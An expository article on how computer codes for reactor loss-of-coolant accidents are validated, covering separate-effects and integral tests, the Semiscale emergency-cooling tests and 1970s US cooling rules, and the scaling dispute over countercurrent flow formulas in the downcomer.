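# Separate-effects and integral-effects test matrices in the validation of reactor accident codes

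## Loss-of-coolant accidents, system codes and the two kinds of test

A loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA) is an accident in which a broken pipe or a stuck-open valve drains water from the cooling circuit of a nuclear reactor. Engineers cannot test a serious LOCA on a full-size power plant, so safety cases rely on system codes, computer programs that calculate water, steam and heat throughout the circuit. Engineers check these codes against experiments. In *CSNI Code Validation Matrix (CCVM) Current Status and Development Needs*, Mascari, Bentaib and colleagues name two kinds of facility for this purpose, separate-effects facilities, where experimenters study one phenomenon or component at a time, and integral-effects facilities, where they run an accident on a scaled model of the whole circuit. From the 1980s the Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI), part of the OECD's Nuclear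 Energy Agency, sorted the best available tests of both kinds into validation matrices, tables that match each phenomenon to the experiments suitable for checking how a code models it.

### The circuit of a pressurised water reactor

Most of these experiments concern the pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. Its core is a few metres tall and consists of tens of thousands of thin metal tubes, called cladding, that hold pellets of uranium oxide. The core stands in a steel pressure vessel. Water at about 155 bar flows up through the core and leaves at roughly 325 °C, and only the high pressure keeps it from boiling.

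The water enters the vessel through the cold legs, pipes some 70 centimetres across, and turns down into the downcomer, the ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the barrel around the core. In the lower plenum, at the bottom, it reverses direction and rises through the core into the upper plenum. Each hot leg carries water from there to a steam generator, a tall heat exchanger with several thousand tubes shaped like an upside-down U. The reactor's water flows up and down inside the tubes, while water in a separate circuit boils on the outside to make steam that drives the turbine. Below the steam generator the pipe dips and rises again to the pump. Engineers call this dip the loop seal because, like the trap under a sink, it can hold a plug of water that blocks steam. The pump then returns the water to the cold leg. Most plants have two to four such loops. One of the hot legs also connects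 to the pressuriser, a tank partly filled with water and partly with steam, whose heaters and sprays keep the pressure of the whole circuit steady.

In a boiling water reactor, the water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine, so there is no pressuriser or steam generator.

### Decay heat and the course of a large break

Control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of fission in the fuel go on decaying and giving off heat. The Way–Wigner formula, a rough approximation, relates this decay heat P to the reactor's earlier full power P₀:

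P/P₀ ≈ 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

Here t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had run before it, both in seconds. After a year at full power, the ratio is about 6 per cent one second after shutdown, 1 per cent after an hour and 0.4 per cent after a day. For a large plant with a thermal power of 3,420 megawatts, these ratios correspond to roughly 200, 35 and 15 megawatts. At atmospheric pressure, 35 megawatts boils away about 15 kilograms of water every second.

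If the water runs out, the cladding overheats and its zirconium alloy reacts with steam. The reaction produces hydrogen and more heat, and it leaves the metal brittle. Analysts therefore judge a LOCA mainly by the peak cladding temperature.

The emergency core cooling system has to keep the fuel temperature down. High-pressure pumps can inject a modest flow while the circuit is still near its working pressure. Accumulators, which are tanks of cold water under compressed nitrogen, need no pumps. Once the circuit pressure falls below theirs (around 40 bar in many plants), check valves open and the gas pushes the water in. Low-pressure pumps with a much larger flow then take over, drawing first from a storage tank and later from the water that has collected on the floor of the containment building.

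How much each of these contributes depends on the size of the break. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency classes breaks of up to 25 per cent of the area of the largest pipe connected to the vessel as small and intermediate, and anything above that as large. The classic large break is a cold leg that breaks completely and loses water from both ends. Analysts divide such an accident into blowdown, refill and reflood. The agency's *Validation Matrix for the Assessment of Thermal-Hydraulic Codes for VVER LOCA* (2001) applies the same division to Soviet-designed pressurised water reactors.

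Blowdown lasts about 20 to 30 seconds. The pressure collapses and the water flashes to steam. The outflow soon becomes critical, meaning that the steam-water mixture leaves the hole at the highest speed it can reach there, and a lower pressure outside no longer increases the flow. Without dense water to slow the neutrons down, the chain reaction stops even before the control rods take effect. Flow through the core stalls or reverses. In normal operation the centres of the fuel pellets are well above 1,000 °C, far hotter than the cladding. This stored heat now flows into the cladding, which steam can barely cool, and the cladding temperature climbs by hundreds of degrees in seconds.

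The accumulators start to inject before blowdown is over, but steam flowing up the downcomer can carry much of their water round the vessel and out of the break. Refill begins when the steam slows enough for the water to fall, and ends when the water in the lower plenum reaches the bottom of the core. During refill, which lasts ten seconds or so, the fuel rods are surrounded by almost stagnant steam and heat up steadily.

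In the next phase, reflood, water enters the core from below and boils violently on the hot metal, and the steam carries up droplets that cool the rods above. The quench front, the line at which water wets the cladding again, takes a minute or more to move up the rods. Only the weight of the water column in the downcomer pushes water into the core, and the steam has to pass through the hot legs, the steam generators and the pumps to reach the break. Droplets that evaporate in the hot steam generator tubes add to the volume of steam and raise the back-pressure on the core. This effect, called steam binding, slows the reflood, so the cooling of a fuel rod depends on conditions in tubes many metres away.

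In a small break, by contrast, the pressure falls slowly, steam and water have time to separate under gravity, and the steam generators may have to remove heat that the escaping water does not carry off.

### What a system code calculates

The user of a system code divides the plant into cells, typically hundreds or thousands, each representing, for example, a stretch of cold leg, a slice of the core or a length of steam generator tubing. This division is called the nodalisation. At each time step, the code calculates how much water, steam and heat passes between neighbouring cells. D'Auria (2014), in *Thermal Hydraulic Codes, their Potentialities and Uncertainties*, lists three modules: balance equations for the fluid, Fourier's equation for heat conduction in solids, and neutron kinetics equations, which supply the fission power.

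The first system codes, at the beginning of the 1970s, had only three balance equations for the fluid, as Petruzzi and D'Auria (2008), in *Thermal-Hydraulic System Codes in Nulcear Reactor Safety and Qualification Procedures*, recount. These treated steam and water as one uniform mixture that moves at a single speed and has a single temperature. That is a poor picture of a pipe in which steam races over a slow layer of water, or of cold emergency water meeting hot steam. Later developers added separation by gravity and then allowed the two to differ in speed and temperature. The full version has six equations, one each for the mass, momentum and energy of the steam and the same again for the water. For steam in a vertical pipe, the mass and (slightly simplified) momentum equations are:

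∂(αρ)/∂t + ∂(αρu)/∂z = Γ

αρ (∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂z) = −α ∂p/∂z − αρg − F_wall − F_water

Here α is the fraction of the volume filled by steam, ρ and u are the steam's density and upward velocity, and p is the pressure. The left-hand side and the terms with p and g follow from the laws of mechanics. Those laws don't determine Γ, the mass of steam that boiling adds per cubic metre per second, or the friction terms F_wall and F_water, which represent drag from the pipe wall and from the water. They don't determine the heat-transfer terms in the energy equations either. Closure relations are the formulas for these quantities, without which there are more unknowns than equations.

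The closure formulas have to come from measurement because averaging over a cell discards the information needed to determine them. For example, if steam rises through water as spherical bubbles of diameter d, the surface between steam and water in each cubic metre is 6α/d, where α is the fraction of the volume filled by steam. When α is 0.2, bubbles one millimetre across have 1,200 square metres of surface and bubbles five millimetres across have 240. The drag changes accordingly, but the six equations do not contain d. They also do not show whether the steam forms bubbles, long slugs, or a core of gas inside a film of water. Developers therefore fit formulas to laboratory data and add a flow regime map, a chart that selects the formula according to the steam fraction and the flow rates.

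Such formulas are only as general as the experiments behind them. *The OECD/NEA/CSNI SOAR on Scaling* (Bestion, D'Auria and colleagues, 2016), a state-of-the-art report on the use of small-scale experiments, warns that their constants sometimes come from curve fitting and may depend strongly on the shape and size of the test section and on the state of the fluid. The flow regime maps hold for steady or nearly steady flow that has had room to develop, but in an accident the flow can change rapidly and may never settle.

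Some codes avoid the difficulty by being deliberately pessimistic. *Plans for Assessment of Best Estimate LWR Systems Codes* (Fabic and Andersen, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separated evaluation-model codes, which combine the most pessimistic events and processes, from best-estimate codes, which describe the physics as realistically as possible. It held that realism allows a code to be checked thoroughly against experiments. A pessimistic code should disagree with measurements, so a disagreement reveals little about whether its physics is sound.

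### Why one kind of test cannot replace the other

In a separate-effects test, the experimenter sets the boundary conditions. To study reflood, for example, a laboratory can stand a bundle of electrically heated rods in a channel, set the power, the pressure and the speed at which water enters from below, and record when each part of each rod is wet again. According to Krištof's *Verification and validation of the computer codes*, a lecture for the International Atomic Energy Agency, such rigs are relatively easy to build, have clear boundary conditions, and let experimenters choose their instruments for the one phenomenon they are studying. Krištof also describes the rigs as full size. Bestion and colleagues say only that many work at full scale or with water and steam at plant conditions, and that distortions can remain, for instance where a channel is too narrow to show how the flow spreads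 sideways.

Bundle tests are limited by these imposed conditions. A pump sets the flooding speed in the test, whereas in a plant it depends on the steam the core produces and the resistance that steam meets on its way to the break. A code could therefore reproduce every bundle test well and still calculate the wrong flooding speed for a reactor. Aksan (2007), in *The CSNI Separate Effects Test and Integral Test Facility Matrices*, similarly notes that the phenomena on the CSNI list range from friction between steam and water, a basic property of any two-phase flow, to loop-seal clearing, which is essentially a behaviour of the whole system.

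Integral tests supply this coupling, but they make the causes of errors harder to identify. If the calculated cladding temperature is wrong, the fault may lie in the break flow, the reflood heat transfer, the pump model or the nodalisation. A correct temperature may also be the result of compensating errors, which cancel each other. Integral facilities are also small. Bestion and colleagues report that specialists use data from them to understand accidents and validate codes, but do not consider the data directly applicable to a full-size plant. The code must therefore extrapolate to the plant, and its closure relations ought to have passed tests at or near full size. Aksan cites this scaling difficulty as a further reason for separate-effects tests, and recommends a good overlap of data from different facilities, because success on several of them is some confirmation that a phenomenon is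 well understood.

Designers of integral facilities have mostly scaled down the plant by keeping power in proportion to volume. According to Krištof's listing, the Large Scale Test Facility (LSTF) in Japan has the full height of a four-loop Westinghouse plant and 1/48 of its volume. If the heaters also deliver 1/48 of the power, every kilogram of water receives as much heat per second as in the reactor, and at equal pressure events unfold in real time. Full height preserves the weight of the water columns that drive natural circulation, and reducing flow areas to 1/48 keeps the velocities right. But a round pipe with 1/48 of the area has about 1/7 of the diameter, and therefore about seven times as much wall per litre of water. The steel then stores and loses too much heat, and friction over the same length is too high. The Froude number u/√(gD), where D is the pipe diameter, helps to determine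 whether steam and water settle into layers in a horizontal pipe. It is about 2.6 times too large in the smaller pipe. A designer can widen the hot leg to correct it, but the velocity there is then wrong. Bestion and colleagues explain that the dimensionless conservation laws give a list of ratios that should be equal in model and plant, and that no reduced-scale facility can match them all at once. The distortions grow as the model shrinks, and the American Semiscale rig held only 0.195 cubic metres of water, compared with 8.3 in LSTF.

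### Verification and validation

Aksan, who helped write the CSNI's separate-effects matrix, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification means showing that a code behaves as intended, which requires that its equations properly represent the model its developers intended and that they programmed and solved those equations correctly. It doesn't test whether the model is physically accurate, so a verified code can still contain a bad formula for friction. Verification needs no experiment, and Krištof assigns it almost entirely to the developers.

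Validation compares a model's predictions with measurements, which by Aksan's definition must be independent of those used to develop the model. Otherwise the comparison shows only how well the developers fitted the model to its own data. The definition also requires that the testing cover the range of conditions in which the model will be used, and that it be sufficient to ensure an "acceptable level of predictive accuracy". Aksan adds that the acceptable level is a matter of judgement and varies with the problem. An error of 50 °C in the peak cladding temperature hardly matters if the calculated peak is 600 °C, but close to the temperature at which the cladding fails, it may change the conclusion about whether the cladding survives.

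A code's results also depend on its user. Krištof lists the choices that a flexible code leaves to the user, including the cells and flow paths, material properties and time-step control. Two analysts using the same validated code can therefore get different answers for the same experiment.

The condition on range is the hardest to meet. Bestion and colleagues concede that a code that has passed its tests from the smallest to the largest available scale is still not guaranteed for everything that may happen in a plant, though they say true validation should provide that guarantee.

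## Before 1974: the Semiscale injection tests and the first cooling rules

### Emergency cooling justified by calculation

Until the mid-1960s, American regulators counted on the containment building to hold back radioactivity even if a reactor core melted. Larger plants weakened the case for this, because their cores gave off far more decay heat and manufacturers had not enlarged the containments in proportion. In 1966, for example, the utility Consolidated Edison applied to build a second reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, with an electrical output of 916 megawatts, three times that of the first.

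The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards was a panel of experts that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed nuclear power. According to Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the committee asked the manufacturers that summer what would stop the molten fuel, and neither General Electric nor Westinghouse had a sure answer. Westinghouse offered a water-cooled "core catcher" beneath the vessel, but did not regard it as proven. Both companies relied on preventing a melt, and agreed to strengthen their emergency cooling.

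From then on, the safety of large plants depended on systems that nobody had tested under accident conditions. The AEC set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and six of its members came from industry. Its October 1967 report was the first official public admission that containment might fail after a loss-of-coolant accident. It also concluded, based on small laboratory experiments, that "sufficient reliance" could be placed on existing emergency cooling. Ergen and a minority of his colleagues nearly dissented because they considered many of the conclusions "judgments rather than solid fact". The AEC's regulatory staff also found the test data inadequate. Edson Case, one of its directors, thought that data from existing plants could be extrapolated to larger ones, but asked "how much confidence can one place in these extrapolations".

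Engineers relied on computer programs in place of decisive experiments. According to Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, they had designed emergency cooling almost entirely from greatly simplified calculations. The AEC planned to check these calculations in LOFT, a small test reactor at its Idaho site, but by early 1970 it did not expect the decisive experiments before late 1974. Spending on water-reactor safety research had meanwhile fallen from more than $30 million a year to about $23 million, partly because the AEC gave priority to breeder reactors. The manufacturers declined to replace the lost funding because they thought their designs were already safe enough.

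### The Semiscale tests

To prepare for LOFT, the Idaho engineers had been running blowdown experiments since 1965 on the smaller Semiscale rig. By 1970 it had one complete loop, with a pump and a steam generator, and a vessel containing 120 electrically heated rods. The heated part of each rod was 9 inches (23 centimetres) long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. The dimensions in Olson's *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* (1972) imply a total volume of a little over a third of a cubic metre. A later version had a volume of 0.195 cubic metres.

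Engineers first injected emergency water in Test 845, according to Aerojet Nuclear Company's *Semiscale blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) project test report*. The computer programs predicted that the water would cool the core. Walker counts four injection tests in November and December 1970, in which about 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out of the break without reaching the core. In February 1971 the contractor reported "little or no cooling by the emergency coolant". The series continued until March, according to *Proving the Principle*, Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site.

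Olson's report covers Tests 848, 849 and 850. In two earlier tests, the injected water had collected at the bottom of the vessel and then shot out of the break as soon as injection ended. The engineers designed the new tests to find out why. They suspected the accumulator's nitrogen, which follows the last of the water into the vessel. For Test 848 they added a fast-closing valve that kept out most of the gas. In Test 849 they closed the valve earlier, with about 95 per cent of the water injected, so that no gas entered. They also opened a bypass around the lowest point of the loop, where a plug of water might have trapped pressure. Test 850 had no injection and served as a comparison.

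In Test 848 the operators brought the circuit to about 158 bar and the core to 1.16 megawatts, then burst a disc in the cold leg. The hole had a tenth of the pipe's cross-section, but relative to the volume it had to drain, it was about as large as a complete cold-leg break in a big plant. After nine seconds the pressure had dropped to about 42 bar and the accumulator began to inject water. Over the next 29 seconds about 74 litres ran directly into the vessel, enough to cover the heated core.

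For the first eight to ten seconds of injection, steam flowing backwards through the core swept most of this water out of the break. The rest fell to the bottom of the vessel. As the steam slowed, the water level rose until it blocked the steam's path to the break. Pressure then repeatedly built up behind the water and escaped, and this chugging apparently expelled nearly all the water that had collected. The bottom of the vessel never held more than about 34 kilograms of water, too little to reach the lower end of the core. Cladding temperatures did not differ significantly between the tests with injection and the one without.

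The tests established where the water went, but they could not show how hot real fuel would become because the operators switched off the heaters when the cladding reached 900 °F (482 °C). This happened six to eight seconds after the break, before any emergency water went in.

### A small rig and a general code

The AEC tried to keep the results internal while its staff studied them. On 26 May 1971 the *Washington Post* reported them on its front page, and the AEC replied the next day that Semiscale did not accurately simulate the design or operation of a real plant. Olson also argued that the differences between the rig and a large reactor "make invalid any direct extrapolation", and that the parts of the rig called "core" and "steam generator" were never meant as scale models.

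According to their laboratory's own history, the Idaho scientists who went to Washington to explain their findings met people who were reluctant to believe that the results applied to large reactors. These doubts had substance. The rig had a single loop, while a plant has two to four, so water and steam had fewer alternative paths and the emergency water could bypass the core more easily. A rig that small also has proportionally more hot metal than a plant, which makes extra steam.

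Primack and von Hippel answered that an unrealistic model reflects most directly on the computer programs, and that the predicted performance of real emergency cooling came from programs of the same kind. Their point holds despite the AEC's objection. Although the 90 per cent loss in Semiscale could not be applied directly to a power station, a code should be able to calculate the rig as it was, with one loop and a core 23 centimetres tall. If the code predicts that water reaches the core, but in the experiment it flows out of the break, the code is missing something, and it may be missing the same thing when applied to a plant. Olson's report likewise said the purpose of the data was to measure the maturity of the codes.

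The dispute did not settle how much water a full-size vessel would lose, and engineers could not measure this at full scale until the 1980s. A scientist who worked on the experiments told Walker's sources that he felt fairly sure the core could be flooded, but "we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

### The interim criteria of 1971

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, asked a task force under Stephen Hanauer, a former professor of nuclear engineering, to review the calculation methods within a month. Hanauer soon learned that the engineers had dismantled the Semiscale rig to build a better one and had no money to put it back together. Eight of the twelve researchers working on Semiscale and other support for LOFT were about to lose their jobs.

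A second set of results came from Oak Ridge, where experimenters had heated fuel rods to accident temperatures. The manufacturers' tests had indicated that the cladding would swell by no more than 60 per cent, but at Oak Ridge it sometimes swelled by more than 100 per cent, enough to obstruct the flow of water between rods. The manufacturers also held that cladding would survive up to 2,700 °F (1,482 °C), but the Oak Ridge samples became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 °F (1,371 °C) and after 35 minutes at 1,950 °F (1,066 °C). In June 1971 the AEC cancelled funding for this work. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" during such an accident.

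The AEC announced interim criteria on 19 June 1971, before Hanauer's final report, and they took effect at once. The calculated cladding temperature could not exceed 2,300 °F (1,260 °C), no more than 1 per cent of the cladding could react with water or steam, and the cladding had to cool before it became brittle. Manufacturers also had to assume that all emergency water injected during blowdown bypassed the core, a loss of a quarter to a third of the total supply. This last requirement came directly from the Semiscale tests. The criteria forced a few plants to run at lower power, with estimated reductions of 7 or 8 per cent at the two Turkey Point reactors in Florida and 2 per cent at Indian Point II.

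Walker judges that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons, with more than fifty plant applications under review and a congressional hearing three days away. The staff believed the criteria were safe enough until better data arrived, and some tests on core sprays and heat transfer had supported earlier calculations. But members of Hanauer's group still disagreed over whether the computer programs were reliable.

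Opposition came from the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded in 1969 by academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to challenge the military misuse of technology. Its July 1971 report called for a moratorium on new operating licences and received national television coverage. The report contained no new technical information, and Henry Kendall, later the group's main technical expert, admitted afterwards that he had been unsure of basic differences between the two main reactor types when it appeared. The group's second report, in October, was a more serious challenge because it drew on the AEC's own experiments. The group argued that the interim criteria assumed the core would keep its shape, although rods at Oak Ridge had swollen and burst hundreds of degrees below the permitted temperature. In November, Kendall and his colleagues, the economist Daniel Ford and the physicist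 James MacKenzie, visited Oak Ridge and were surprised that the scientists there largely agreed with them.

### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

In November 1971 the AEC ordered a public hearing on whether to keep or change the interim criteria. A month later the board considering Indian Point II announced that, given the uncertainties, it did not have enough information to grant a licence.

The hearing opened in January 1972. Ford and Kendall (1974), in *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, list the participants as the regulatory staff of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the four American reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, an alliance of sixty citizens' groups. They also note that the hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The intervenors had no laboratory or code of their own, and made their case largely by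 questioning the other side's witnesses. By April 1973 they had spent more than 50 of the 122 hearing days on this questioning, according to the AEC's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973), and the transcript had passed 22,000 pages.

The staff presented thirteen witnesses in support of its position, along with five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet, which by then ran the Idaho tests. Some of these laboratory witnesses disagreed, at least at first, with parts of the staff's technical case. The staff also entered into the record the views of two of its own members who largely rejected its original position. Ford testified in August 1972 that he had been astonished by how many people in the nuclear community held views so far from the official one.

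The AEC barred participants from arguing about the causes or probability of a pipe break, on the grounds that the rule assumed the accident and concerned only whether the cooling would control it. It also declined to make the members of its safeguards committee testify in person. In a written answer, the committee conceded that some parts of the cooling analysis had not yet been proven conservative, but maintained that reactors could operate without undue risk.

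The evidence on brittle cladding changed the staff's position. In its concluding statement of April 1973, the staff proposed lowering the temperature limit and adding a separate limit on oxidation. It also wanted calculations to explicitly account for swelling and rupture, an issue the intervenors had pressed since 1971.

### The final rule

The AEC adopted the rule at the end of December 1973 and published it in January 1974. Its limits are in section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*. The peak cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17 per cent of the original cladding thickness at any point. The hydrogen generated may not exceed 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must stay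 in a shape that water can cool, and the system must keep removing decay heat for as long as necessary.

The oxidation limit is there because damage depends on time as well as temperature. For the reaction of zirconium with steam, the rule prescribes the Baker–Just formula:

w² = 33.3 × 10⁶ × t × exp(−45,500/RT)

Here w is the zirconium consumed, in milligrams per square centimetre of surface, t is the time in seconds, T is the temperature in kelvin, and R is the gas constant, 1.987 calories per mole per kelvin. For cladding 0.6 millimetres thick that oxidises on the outside only, the formula gives 17 per cent oxidation after about an hour at 1,066 °C, about 12 minutes at 1,204 °C, and two and a half minutes at 1,371 °C. The Oak Ridge samples that turned brittle at 1,066 °C would have satisfied a rule that limited only temperature. Later research found other ways in which cladding becomes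 brittle, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing from the AEC in 1975, cited them in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, a proposal to change the rule.

The second part of the rule, *Appendix K to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, prescribes the method of calculation. As adopted, it required the analyst to assume that the reactor had been running at 1.02 times its licensed power and that decay heat was 1.2 times the value in a 1971 draft standard for a reactor that had run for an infinite time. The rough Way–Wigner formula shows the approximate effect. For a 3,420-megawatt plant one minute after shutdown, it gives about 87 megawatts of decay heat after a year's operation, and about 115 megawatts with the higher power, the 1.2 multiplier and infinite operation.

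For a cold-leg break, the analyst must also subtract all the emergency water injected during the bypass period, even if the code calculates that some of it would reach the lower plenum. Once a spot on a fuel rod has lost contact with liquid water during blowdown, the calculation may not return it to efficient boiling before blowdown ends, even if local conditions seem to justify it. While water rises through the core at less than one inch per second, the calculation may count only cooling by steam, not by the droplets the steam carries.

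### What a pessimistic calculation can support

Section 50.46 applies its limits to the "calculated cooling performance" of the emergency system. The case for a licence then rests on a chain of two inequalities:

actual peak temperature ≤ calculated peak temperature ≤ 1,204 °C

The applicant runs the code to show that the calculated temperature is below the limit, and relies on pessimistic assumptions to ensure that the real temperature would be lower still. The two temperatures do not need to be close. If the calculation gives 1,150 °C and the real peak would be 700 °C, the prediction is poor but the licence is still sound. This made the approach attractive in 1973, when regulators had to decide about dozens of plants and the experiments that might have supported a realistic prediction were years away. The NRC permitted realistic calculations in 1988, but observed in 2000 that most evaluations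 still followed Appendix K.

The first inequality is the weak point, because an assumption that makes one phase of the accident worse can make another milder. For example, a higher flow out of the break empties the vessel sooner, but it also lowers the pressure sooner and so brings the accumulators in earlier. For break flow, Appendix K requires at least three calculations with different multipliers, from 0.6 to 1.0, because the worst value is not obvious in advance. Nobody could check every combination of assumptions in a code this way, and the safeguards committee had admitted this about some of them in its written answer.

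Pessimistic assumptions help only with processes that the developers have thought of. A code from 1969 could have overstated decay heat by 20 per cent and still predicted that the emergency water would reach the core on time, because its developers did not expect steam to carry the water out of the break.

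## From the 1970s: separate-effects tests and the formulas drawn from them

The Semiscale tests showed in 1970 that steam could sweep emergency water out of a broken pipe. Steam flow, pressure and water level all changed together within seconds, so the tests did not show how much steam that takes in a vessel of a given size. The NRC therefore paid for experiments on the downcomer alone, with steam blowing up it against falling water.

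### One phenomenon at a time

Creare, an engineering firm in Hanover, New Hampshire, did much of this work. Rothe (1979), in *Technical Summary Attachment to ECC Bypass RIL*, describes how the firm separated effects that overlap in an accident. Its engineers began with a steady steam flow and water at boiling point, so that almost no steam condensed. They then used colder water, steam flows that fell with time, and vessel walls hotter than the water. Creare ran more than 600 tests in a vessel 1/15 the size of a reactor's, and Battelle Columbus Laboratories ran a similar programme at 1/15 and 2/15 scale.

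*1/5-Scale Countercurrent Flow Data Presentation and Discussion* (Crowley, Rothe and Sam, 1981) describes the test procedure for Creare's largest vessel, which was 89 centimetres across with a downcomer gap of 3.8 centimetres. The operators heated the water to about 100 °C, set the steam flow with a valve and let it run for several minutes to drive out air. Then they injected water through three cold legs at a preset rate of about 32 or 63 litres per second. The rate at which the lower plenum filled showed how much water got past the steam. Each test produced one data point, and the operators repeated it with other steam flows to trace a curve.

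The team tried to keep other effects out of the tests. The steam arrived up to 50 °C above its boiling point, and hot walls might have boiled some of the water, so the team repeated tests with steam that had not preheated the walls and got closely matching results. They also made the broken leg 44 centimetres wide, compared with 15 for the intact legs, to limit the rise in vessel pressure at high steam flows.

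### The Wallis relation

Engineers call the limit on falling water "flooding" or countercurrent flow limitation. (This flooding has nothing to do with the flooding speed in a reflood test.) The standard formula for it carries the name of Graham Wallis of Dartmouth College. It uses superficial velocities: j_s is the volume of steam flowing per second divided by the whole cross-section of the channel, and j_w is the same for water. Dividing each by a speed that depends on gravity, density and the channel's size gives the dimensionless velocities:

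j*_s = j_s √ρ_s / √[gD(ρ_w − ρ_s)]

j*_w = j_w √ρ_w / √[gD(ρ_w − ρ_s)]

Here ρ_s and ρ_w are the densities of steam and water, g is the acceleration of gravity and D is the diameter of the channel.

Glaeser and Rohatgi (2019), in *Scaling Ability of the Counter-Current Flow Limitation (CCFL) Correlations*, derive the formula for a horizontal pipe, where the two streams pass each other in layers. Waves on the water grow until the push of the moving fluids equals the weight of a wave as tall as the pipe:

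(√ρ_s v_s + √ρ_w v_w)² = gD(ρ_w − ρ_s)

The real speeds v_s and v_w are higher than the superficial ones, because each fluid has only part of the pipe to itself. If steam fills a fraction α, then v_s = j_s/α and v_w = j_w/(1 − α), and the balance becomes:

j*_s/α + j*_w/(1 − α) = 1

Nobody sets α in advance. The limit lies at the value of α that lets the most water through for a given steam flow, which is the value that makes the left-hand side smallest. That smallest value is (√j*_s + √j*_w)², so at the limit √j*_s + √j*_w = 1. Experimenters keep this form and fit two constants to their data:

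√j*_s + m√j*_w = C

For tubes, Wallis found m = 1 and C between 0.7 and 1.0, depending on the shape of the channel and how the water enters. For the downcomer, Creare replaced D with W, the ring's average circumference, and fitted m = 0.8 and C = 0.40 to its 1/30- and 1/15-scale data with water at boiling point. A code can use this fitted equation as a closure relation to calculate how much emergency water flows down the downcomer.

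A full-size downcomer at 4 bar, with W = 14.5 metres and a gap of 25 centimetres, has a cross-section of 3.63 square metres. Steam at that pressure has a density of 2.16 kilograms per cubic metre, and boiling water about 923. The reference speed √[gW(ρ_w − ρ_s)/ρ_s] is 246 metres per second for steam, and the equivalent for water is 11.9 metres per second.

If 200 kilograms of steam rise every second, then j_s = 200/(2.16 × 3.63) = 25.5 metres per second, j*_s = 25.5/246 = 0.104, and its square root is 0.322. The relation then gives √j*_w = (0.40 − 0.322)/0.8 = 0.098, so j*_w = 0.0096 and j_w = 0.114 metres per second, or about 380 kilograms of water per second. If the accumulators inject 1,500 kilograms per second, three-quarters of it goes out of the break. No water falls once √j*_s reaches 0.40, at a steam speed of 39 metres per second, or about 310 kilograms per second.

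### The disagreement over size

The example extends a formula fitted to vessels less than 40 centimetres across to one nearly five metres across. In the Wallis relation, the steam speed needed to hold up all the water grows with the square root of the channel's size. That cannot go on for ever in a vertical channel, because surface tension lets waves grow only to a certain size before the steam tears them apart. The size is of the order of √[σ/g(ρ_w − ρ_s)], where σ is the surface tension, and Glaeser and Rohatgi give 2.4 millimetres for water and steam at 4 bar. Putting this length in place of D turns j* into the Kutateladze number:

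K_s = j_s √ρ_s / [gσ(ρ_w − ρ_s)]^¼

The formula based on the Kutateladze number, K_s, does not include the size of the vessel. In 1969 Pushkina and Sorokin measured the gas speed at which water stops falling in vertical tubes and found a limit of K_s = 3.2. The air-water tests in Dartmouth College's *Effect of scale on two-phase countercurrent flow flooding* support the Wallis relation for tubes two inches (5 centimetres) wide and the Kutateladze formula for tubes of six inches or more, where the limiting gas speed seemed to be the same whatever the width.

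For steam and boiling water at 4 bar, the two formulas give these speeds for complete bypass:

| Downcomer | Wallis form, C = 0.40 | Kutateladze form, K_s = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/15 scale | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 1/5 scale | 18 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Full size | 39 m/s | 10 m/s |

The two formulas agree almost exactly at the scale of most of the tests and differ by a factor of four at plant scale. In a full-size downcomer, the Kutateladze limit of 10 metres per second corresponds to only about 80 kilograms of steam per second, compared with 310 for the Wallis limit. *Progress on ECC Bypass Scaling* (Rothe, Crowley and Block, 1978) fitted nearly all the small-vessel data with one threshold but called the methods of extrapolating to full size "equivocal". Battelle's air-water data at 2/15 scale favoured the Kutateladze form, and Dartmouth's at the same scale contradicted it. In 1979 Rothe's best estimate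 was that the Wallis form would fit everything up to 2/15 scale, but he recommended the Kutateladze limit for licensing because it was more pessimistic. He also asked for a few tests in a much larger vessel.

Results from Creare's 1/5-scale vessel suggested that the pessimistic view was correct. Glaeser and Rohatgi represent the data with a Kutateladze relation in which water stops falling at K_s = 3.2, the same value as in the tubes.

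### The Upper Plenum Test Facility

A full-size test with a heated core and complete loops would have been too expensive and technically impractical, so Germany, Japan and the United States divided the problem in the 2D/3D programme. *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* (Damerell and Simons, 1993) gives its cost as about 500 million dollars over some 15 years. Its founders described it as the largest research programme in reactor safety. No money passed between the partners. Japan ran two facilities with electrically heated cores at about 1/20 scale, the Cylindrical Core Test Facility and the Slab Core Test Facility. Germany built the Upper Plenum Test Facility (UPTF) at Mannheim, with a full-size vessel, downcomer and loops. The United States supplied advanced instruments and the system code TRAC, which was to link the three sets of results.

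UPTF used a simulator in place of a heated core to inject steam and water at rates the operators chose, and other simulators replaced the steam generators and pumps. For the downcomer, it was a separate-effects test like Creare's, with at least 25 times the cross-section of the 1/5-scale model.

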